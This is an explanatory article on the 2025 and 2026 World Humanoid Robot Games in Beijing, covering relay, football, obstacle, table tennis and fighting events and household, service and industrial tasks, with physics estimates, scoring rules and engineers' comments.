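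Timing a fast handover is difficult. Suppose the incoming robot runs at 10 metres per second and the outgoing one accelerates steadily at 4 metres per second every second. The outgoing robot has to set off when the incoming one is 12.5 metres behind if they are to draw level just as their speeds match. If it leaves a fifth of a second too early, it will stay 2 metres ahead unless it slows down.

It is safer for the second robot to wait until the first comes alongside. This adds time because every leg then starts from a standstill, but not nearly enough to explain the relay result. Four separate 100-metre runs at the winning sprint time would take only about 35 seconds.

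The robots also had to avoid hitting each other. Shan Songjunjie, a member of Team Tiangong, told Global Times that large robots could easily collide on the 2.1-metre-wide track if they followed preset paths at high speed. Two robots 50 centimetres wide, running side by side, would leave a total of 1.1 metres of the track's width free. In 2025 the handover zone was 2.44 metres wide, which left slightly more room.

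Stopping is another problem. Sprinters in the 100 metres ran into a padded barrier, but the first three robots in a relay finish their runs in the middle of the track, where a fall could block a teammate. X-Humanoid developers told Yicai that they could slow their robots down in training without them falling, and blamed the sprint crashes on a barrier too close to the finish. A robot running at 10 metres per second and slowing by 5 metres per second each second would need 10 metres to stop, a third of the handover zone.

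Team Tiangong probably ran well below its top speed because it had no opponent in the final. It only had to finish, so it had little to gain from a risky handover. Its time may also include penalties. In 2025, a failed handover added 10, 30 or 60 seconds, depending on how far apart the robots were.

The number of teams that failed shows the difficulty better than the winning time does. A relay team has to complete four legs and three handovers. If each of the seven steps succeeded 64 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about one team in 23 would complete all seven. That is close to what happened, although some of the 21 unsuccessful teams may have failed on the first leg, before any handover. Shan said the race was useful for studying how robots accelerate, slow down and coordinate at speed.

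### Football

Tsinghua University's team won the large-size five-a-side tournament at both Games. All About Industries' *How humanoid robots performed at the first world games* instead lists football among the 2025 gold medals of two Beijing robot makers, Neotix Robotics and Booster Robotics. Both could be right, because university teams often play with robots they have bought, and Booster supplied a football robot, the T1, that year.

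The 2025 games included three-a-side and five-a-side football tournaments. The smaller pitch measured 16 by 11 metres and the larger 24 by 16. The large-size five-a-side event returned in 2026, and a Reuters photograph in Prothom Alo's *When robots take the field* shows Booster's newer robot, the T2, in a quarterfinal. Much smaller robots also played.

Foreign teams did better in football than in most other events. 快科技 lists HTWK Robots from Germany, whIRLwind Amsterdam from the Netherlands and SPQR from Italy among the 2026 medallists. HTWK Robots and SPQR are long-standing RoboCup teams, so their medals probably came from football. Harold Ruiter, who operated robots for a Dutch five-a-side team, told Global Times that his team also used Chinese-made robots. Teams with the same hardware need better software to win.

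A football robot has to get from a camera image to a kick in several steps. Teams differ in the details, but the usual method begins with a neural network that finds the ball, the goalposts, the pitch lines and the other robots in each image. The software then works out how far away each one is. For a ball on the ground, the distance is roughly

d = h / tan θ

where h is the height of the camera and θ is the angle of the ball below the horizontal. With a camera 1.2 metres up, a ball 10 degrees below the horizontal is 6.8 metres away.

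Distant balls are hard to locate accurately. If the robot's head tips by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimated distance to a ball can change from 6.8 to 7.6 metres. For a ball just over a metre away, the same error changes the estimate by only about 4 centimetres, so the estimate gets much better as the robot approaches. Because a walking robot rocks with every step, it has to measure the tilt of its head continuously.

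The robot also has to work out where it is on the pitch. It compares the lines and goalposts it can see with a stored map, and estimates its position from its own steps between sightings. The two ends of a pitch look alike, so a robot that loses track of its position after a fall could attack the wrong goal.

Next, the robot chooses whether to shoot, pass, dribble or leave the ball to a teammate. To shoot, it has to walk to the correct side of the ball, place one foot beside it and swing the other leg without losing its balance. An error of a few centimetres in foot placement can spoil the kick.

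Cheng Hao of Booster told Global Times that the T2 needs only 100 milliseconds to go from seeing the goal to deciding where to shoot, because its onboard computer is more powerful than the T1's. This is the maker's own figure, and it covers only the decision. The delay hardly matters when the ball is stationary, but a ball rolling at 2 metres per second would move 20 centimetres in that time. Walking into position at the ball takes far longer, so a faster computer alone would not make the game much quicker.

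Robots on the same team also have to coordinate. Suppose two teammates are 3 and 3.3 metres from the ball. If each can misjudge the distance by half a metre, both may calculate that they are closer and walk towards it. To avoid this, teammates often share their estimates by radio and apply a fixed rule, such as sending the robot with the earliest estimated arrival. They can still get in each other's way if messages are late or the estimates disagree.

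In 2025, some five-a-side football players tripped their own teammates and ended up in a pile, according to China.org.cn's *The World Humanoid Robot Games are back* (2026). The standard of play was still uneven in 2026. RTHK's *World Humanoid Robot Games dazzle fans in Beijing* (2026) describes clumsy, barely defended goals and a toddler-sized robot that kicked the ball over the knee-high barrier around the pitch.

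Zhou Changjiu, president of RoboCup Asia-Pacific, called football a more complex test than running because a robot has to recognise the ball, its teammates and its opponents while they all move. Zhou's organisation helps run the Games and promotes robot football, but the comparison is fair because a sprinting robot's control program can be excellent without any of these abilities.

### The obstacle races

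The obstacle races were the exception to the autonomy rule in 2026. Operators remotely controlled every robot in the final of the new 400-metre obstacle race, according to 央视新闻's *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (2026). Tianjiao won with a Tiangong Omni, the model that had won the small-size 400 metres the day before. AgiBot's Shanghai team came second and Team Tiangong third.

Unitree won the only obstacle race in 2025, which was over 100 metres. Tech Edition's *China hosts the first world humanoid robot games with record-breaking performances* gives a Unitree time of 33.71 seconds for the 100-metre sprint, but that time is probably from the obstacle race, because Unitree did not win the sprint and both of its robots in the sprint final were much faster.

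| | 100-metre obstacle race, 2025 | 400-metre obstacle race, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 10 | 16 |
| Obstacles a team could skip after failing | 4 | 3 |
| Penalty for each skipped obstacle | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 2 minutes 30 seconds |
| Control | Remote or autonomous | Remote for every robot in the final |
| Winner | Unitree | Tianjiao |
| Winning time | 33.71 seconds (probable) | 4 minutes 11.44 seconds |
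| Average speed | 3.0 metres per second | 1.6 metres per second |

The 2025 and 2026 courses were too different for the lower average speed in 2026 to show a decline. The 2025 race had only one hurdle, 30 centimetres high, although some English-language reports call it the "100-metre hurdles". The 2025 rulebook also lists gravel, rubble, two sets of steps, a slalom around five posts, three kinds of slope and a beam 50 centimetres wide. A robot that failed one of the first six obstacles had to go back and try it again.

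The 2026 course added a high platform, a springboard or seesaw, tyres, stepping posts and a crawl passage. 紫牛新闻's *“娇羞跑姿”机器人再夺金！拿下400米障碍赛冠军* (2026) reports that Omni got through every obstacle, so its time should not include a penalty for skipping one. Omni took five and a half times as long as it had over 400 metres on the flat.

Under remote control, an operator typically chooses the direction, the speed and perhaps a type of movement, such as crawling, while the robot's own software controls its joints and keeps it balanced. The operator therefore does much of the seeing and planning, but the robot still has to adapt to the ground under its feet. Chen Bin, who oversaw the athletics events, said that the teams had handled the harder course more smoothly than expected, and credited how well people and robots worked together.

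Guo, Omni's lead developer, told Zhang and Chen that the hardest part was controlling the whole body in response to the surroundings. X-Humanoid trained its robots on recordings of human movement and taught them to get up after a fall. Guo considered falls a normal part of competition.

Other robots struggled, and Yicai reported that one ended up on its back and began to twitch. Li Delong, a motion-control engineer at AgiBot, noticed that most mistakes came on the repeated slopes, the slalom and the crawl passage, where a robot has to change from one movement to another without losing its balance. Li attributed the mistakes to problems with perception, decisions, control and hardware reliability, so better steering by the operator would have prevented only some of them.

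### Table tennis

Table tennis gave robots much less time to react. Tang Minqin, who headed the event's organising committee, told Zhang and Chen that a robot has about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path, choose a stroke and swing. A ball travelling at 9 metres per second covers the length of a table in that time. A robot that took 100 milliseconds to decide, the figure Booster quotes for football, would use a third of the available time before it began to move.

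The robot has to predict where the ball will be, because a racket aimed at its current position would arrive too late. It can estimate the ball's speed from several images and then calculate the effects of gravity, air resistance and the bounce. Spin makes this harder because it bends the ball's path and changes the bounce, and a camera may not capture it clearly. The swing must also be timed precisely, because a ball moving at 9 metres per second travels 9 centimetres in a hundredth of a second.

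All 12 table tennis teams used the same model of robot, which was 1.73 metres tall and played without remote control or preset movements. The event was therefore a better comparison of software than the track races, where makers entered their own specially built machines. The tournament had reached the knockout rounds by 24 August. Organisers added the event only in June, so teams had less than three months to train.

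Gymnastics also had to be autonomous, but it needs far less perception. In 2025 each robot performed a routine that its team had planned in advance, and could earn up to 8 points for a flip or a handstand and 0.8 for raising its arms. The robot had to sense its own balance, but nothing else on the floor moved. The Galaxea team won the freestyle event in 2026, ahead of two AgiBot teams.

### Fighting

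Neither table tennis nor kickboxing was entirely new to the Games in 2026, although China.org.cn called both new. Outlook India's *World Humanoid Robot Games 2025 Explained* listed table tennis and boxing in the programme for the first edition, and a photograph in Yang and Wang (2026), *Beijing to host second World Humanoid Robot Games in August*, shows a kickboxing match on 15 August 2025. The two sports were probably new only as full medal events.

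People controlled the fighting robots in 2025, as Oitzman (2025) noted in *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight*. Many of their kicks and punches still missed, according to That's Mags.

Who controlled the robots in 2026 is less clear, because accounts differ on whether the autonomy rule covered kickboxing. Zhang and Chen saw some robots get up after a knockdown, fail to find their opponents and wander out of the arena. An autonomous robot that had lost sight of its opponent might well do this, but a confused operator or a damaged sensor could have the same effect.

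The freestyle fighting finals on 24 August included 40-kilogram and 58-kilogram classes. Some robots broke an arm or a leg and carried on. RTHK reported that in a boxing ring the day before, one robot stumbled sideways, folded over the ropes and stayed there until people lifted it away.

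## Household, service and industrial tasks

Practical tasks grew more than any other part of the programme, from six events in 2025 to 21 across nine settings in 2026. Global Times reported that most of the new events, apart from the eight robot-hand tests, required a robot to do a series of different jobs in one run of up to 20 or 30 minutes.

Liu Weiliang, deputy head of Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, said in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) that organisers had surveyed people in commercial services, landscaping and emergency rescue before designing the events. Some contests outside the Oval began on 16 August, six days before the opening ceremony. *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes events in a working hotel, a library and a smart apartment. Another event used a real fire station, according to humanoid.guide's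 *World Humanoid Robot Games adds Robot Home in Beijing*.

### Two boxes in 15 minutes

One 2025 factory task was to move two boxes of engine valves onto a shelf unit. Under the rulebook from the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games Organising Committee, the robot started in a circle 1 metre across, inside a 7-by-5-metre arena. One cart held boxes of intake valves and another held boxes of exhaust valves. Each box weighed about 5 kilograms and had a grip only 1 centimetre deep on either side. The robot had 15 minutes to take one box from each cart, put both in the correct slots and return to the circle. The boxes did not count if the robot failed to return.

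Each round used different shelves. In the final, one box went on the lowest shelf, 18 centimetres above the floor, and the other on the highest, at about 1.4 metres. The slots were 50 centimetres wide and 30 high, about 10 centimetres wider and 8 taller than the boxes.

In the final, each box was worth 40 points, and the fastest robot earned 10 more. Officials multiplied the total by 1.5 if the robot was autonomous, then took off 2 points for each object it knocked over and 3 for each one it dropped or damaged. A perfect autonomous run could score 135, compared with 90 for a remote-controlled one. But an autonomous robot that delivered only one box got 60 points, fewer than the 80 or more for a remote-controlled robot that delivered both.

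Operators worked in a booth with opaque walls, so they presumably relied on the robot's cameras. Teams could map the arena beforehand, and an autonomous robot could therefore start with the locations of the carts and shelves.

### Longer chains of work

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Carry two boxes; in a separate event, move valves from one tray to another | Carry four boxes, sort parts in four kinds of packaging and insert valves into a cylinder head, all in one run |
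| Hotel | Take empty suitcases to rooms; in a separate event, clear rubbish from a bedroom | Take luggage to a room, restock it and make the bed, all in one run |
| Hotel time limit | 20 minutes for each event | 30 minutes for the whole run |
| Score multiplier | 1.5 for autonomy, 1 for remote control | 1 for autonomy, 0.5 for remote control |

Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, told CCTV News that the 2026 factory task came from a real engine assembly line. Carrying the boxes tests strength, sorting the parts tests recognition, and fitting the valves requires accuracy to about a millimetre.

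The hotel event also became more realistic. In 2025 the "rooms" were stickers with doors printed on them, but in 2026 robots had to get luggage through the corridors of a real hotel. Tao cites a post on the Games' official WeChat account in which a contestant said the corridors were narrow. Judges also marked neatness, so a robot that finished in time could still score badly.

The new multipliers give autonomous teams a twofold advantage, up from one and a half times. Autonomous teams also win ties, according to 北青网's *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌* (2026).

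### Charging three cars

In the charging event, a robot had 30 minutes to handle three vehicles. According to the Beijing government, the process included unplugging the connectors, charging the vehicles and returning the connectors to their places. People's Daily describes the task as charging three vehicles in succession or disconnecting the connectors and putting them back, so some runs may have covered only half of the process.

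To charge one car, the robot has to find the connector, lift it from its holder, carry it to the car with its cable, line it up with the socket and push it in. Afterwards it has to release the connector, pull it out and hang it up again. Lining it up leaves little room for error. The weight of the cable tends to tilt the plug, and if the plug goes 5 centimetres into its socket, a tilt of one degree puts the tip nearly a millimetre out of place. Neither account gives a winner or a score.

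### Chores in a home

The home event was new in 2026. It took place in a furnished apartment that the organisers had not adapted for robots, according to 钛媒体, and each robot had 30 minutes. Tao gives the points for each chore:

| Chore | Points | What the robot had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | 75 | Put away scattered things such as toys, a wallet and fruit |
| Folding clothes | 100 | Fold a T-shirt and a pair of jeans on a bed, then put them in a wardrobe |
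| Laundry | 125 | Load a washing machine, put clean clothes on hangers and hang them up |

At some point a voice announced a parcel at the door, and the robot had to stop its chore, bring the parcel in and then resume the chore. Judges deducted points for collisions, dropped objects and boundary crossings. If a person intervened, the whole run counted as remote control.

A perfect remote-controlled run was worth 150 points for the chores. An autonomous robot could score 175 by tidying the living room and folding the clothes, without doing the laundry.

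Galbot, a Beijing robotics company, won with 305 points in 26 minutes 12 seconds. Its two-armed, wheeled G1 robot had loaded the washing machine when the parcel arrived. It put the parcel on the dining table, returned to the bathroom and hung up the clothes. Galbot's score is higher than Tao's total of 300, so the parcel or a fast time must have earned extra points.

To guard against cheating, officials had teams repeat their skills after the run with no network connection. This would have made it much harder for a hidden operator to steer the robot. Teams had up to five attempts, and Galbot got full marks on its first.

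The runner-up also completed every chore autonomously, according to *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩* (赵, 2026), which draws on information from Harbin Engineering University, one of the team's two partners. Most teams failed to hang clothes. A referee told 钛媒体 that after a day and a half only one team had managed it using the left and right hands in turn. The runner-up may have competed later or used another method.

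Tao and 赵 count 38 teams in the event, while 北青网 counts 16, perhaps because it excluded teams that had dropped out in an earlier round.

### Serving food and stocking shelves

Galbot also won the restaurant event, where robots had 20 minutes to complete a spoken order. Each robot had to pick up tongs, take the right food from a cabinet, put it in a microwave and set the timer. It then had to pour at least 200 millilitres of a drink and carry it to the counter. Xinhua reported that robots lost points if they set the timer more than a minute off the required five minutes or spilled too much.

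Galbot's robot finished in 6 minutes 55 seconds and, according to 北青网, made no mistakes. It probably did not have to wait for the food to heat, because a five-minute wait would have left less than two minutes for nearly everything else.

The retail event simulated a supermarket night shift. A robot had 20 minutes to collect the goods on a delivery receipt, find and fill gaps on the shelves, and return two misplaced products. Nearly 100 different products stood close together, and some looked alike. The order and the gaps changed between runs. Galbot took gold, silver and bronze.

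Global Times also reports the three golds, but much of the detail comes from sources that favour Galbot. The company announced its wins in a PR Newswire release, *夺冠率100%！银河通用包揽家庭餐饮商超三大最难赛项金牌，霸榜人形机器人运动会！* (2026), and 北青网 and 钛媒体 both praise it heavily. The claim of a faultless restaurant run is therefore less well supported than the medal results.

AgiBot won six and Galbot three of the 12 golds for practical tasks that Yicai counts outside the robot-hand events. LinkerBot, whose robot hand autonomously fitted 18 screws in five minutes, was one of the few other winners in this part of the Games.

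### Failures and remote control

Beijing Daily published an overall results sheet the day after the Games, but press accounts of the practical tasks give only a few scores and omit completion rates and the number of teams that used remote control.

Most teams in the home, restaurant and retail events used remote control, according to 雷峰网's *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*. A contestant from a large robotics company said that losing half the points hurt, but was better than the robot freezing or wrecking the kitchen. The article is very favourable to Galbot, which gains from the contrast, but the contestant's reasoning makes sense. A team that expects to complete less than half of a task autonomously will score more by steering the robot.

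AgiBot's G2 won gold in the fire event by copying the movements of an operator in a virtual-reality headset, 紫牛新闻 reported. The robot had to identify hazards, close a valve and put out a fire with an extinguisher weighing up to 5 kilograms. Any autonomous rivals must have earned less than half as many points as the G2 before the adjustment.

AgiBot won the library event autonomously. Its team had precisely mapped the library and marked the key positions in advance, and an open-source vision model read the labels on the books. In the office event, many robots printed documents, shredded paper and set out nameplates without help, according to the Beijing government.

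Hardware also failed during an emergency task that required robots to clear four obstacles from a passage, open two windows and set up two barrier posts. One robot's left arm jammed, and it had to continue with its right, its student operator, Chen Jinxin, told 千龙网 (*第二届世界人形机器人运动会呈现怎样的产业进化？*, 2026). Gao Naixiang, an engineer at AgiBot, listed more typical problems for Yicai: robots stopped partway through a movement, misidentified objects or failed to grasp them.

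### Why handling objects is harder than running

Engineers can simulate sprinting well and train a control program over millions of attempts, because a sprinting robot's feet touch one flat surface and each step is much like the last. A robot doing housework touches dozens of different things, many of which move or change shape when touched.

A robot first has to find the object, and its own arm or other things may block the view. The inside of a laundry basket, for example, is hard to see from a camera on the head, so Galbot used a camera on the robot's wrist. Even when the robot can see an object, it may not have enough information about it. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid cup, but a crumpled shirt can take an almost unlimited number of shapes. Galbot's founder, Wang He, told reporters that folding clothes on a bed is much harder than on a table, because the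 mattress sinks and the gripper can catch the sheet.

The robot then has to judge how hard to grip. To hold an object of weight W between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

F = W / (2μ)

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the surfaces grip each other. A 100-gram bun needs about 1 newton from each finger if μ is 0.5, but 2.5 newtons if the surface is slippery and μ is only 0.2. The robot does not know μ in advance, and too much force squashes the bun. Tongs make the problem worse. If the robot squeezes them halfway along, the tips press with at most half the force of the hand, and the fingers no longer touch the food.

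Turning a microwave dial needs a different kind of control. An arm that holds its position stiffly might push back with 20 newtons for every millimetre it is out of place, so a small error in locating the dial could damage it or make the fingers slip. Engineers can program the arm to act like a soft spring that pushes back with, say, half a newton per millimetre. The arm then tolerates errors but gives way more easily when the dial resists. 钛媒体 reports that most teams in the restaurant event repeatedly failed at this kind of operation.

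Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. A simple calculation supports his view. A robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time would complete a 30-step set of chores only about 21 percent of the time. If it could notice and correct four out of five of its mistakes, that figure would rise to 74 percent.

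Roberts considers a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher a harder goal than sending people to the Moon. The scoring of the 2025 hotel cleaning task gives a small example of how hard such chores are for robots. A flattened plastic bottle was worth 12 points and an intact one 9, presumably because the flat one is harder to pick up.

### How much the tasks prove

Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press that true progress will come when humanoids work autonomously for hours in warehouses and factories and "generate real economic value". None of the 2026 tasks lasted longer than about half an hour. A single good run is also weak evidence of reliability, since even a robot that succeeds half the time has a one in four chance of succeeding twice in a row.

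The organisers see the events as a step towards such work. Liu told Xinhua that each completed task is in effect a trial run, and that performance in the contest "provides evidence of commercial viability". That claim is too strong, because a shop owner would also need to know what the robot costs, how quickly it works compared with a person and how often someone has to intervene, and the contest scores don't provide this information.

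Wang He made a more modest claim to Global Times, that the events give the industry a clearer picture of what current models can do. The results support this, showing that at least two teams' robots can complete a long list of chores on their own, while many others still fail at tasks such as hanging up a shirt or turning a dial. Wang has an interest in the events' prestige, but he also acknowledged to 科技日报, in *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (2026), that unfamiliar settings remain a problem because data is expensive and difficult to collect.

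With enough data, a robot can succeed almost every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, considers this the industry's biggest bottleneck. The contests varied some details, such as the order and the gaps on the shelves, but teams knew the list of jobs in advance. Wang would consider it a breakthrough if a robot could do about 80 percent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple instructions, which he expects in two to three years at the earliest and ten at the latest.

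At the closing ceremony, the organisers released more than 2,500 hours of training and competition data for other developers to use, People's Daily reported. In the garden event, robots looked for banned items such as camping stoves and asked people not to lie on the benches. Liu Rujie of Fujitsu's Chinese research centre told Science and Technology Daily that the event let engineers compare their simulations with a real park.

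Galbot's commercial work is closer to what Hurst has in mind. The company says its robots have run a pharmacy around the clock since September 2024, that nearly 100 pharmacies now use them, and that they have supplied more than a million boxes of medicine. If those pharmacies have used the robots for a year on average, each has supplied about 27 boxes a day this way. This record could be good evidence of reliability, but picking 27 boxes a day may not save a pharmacy much money.
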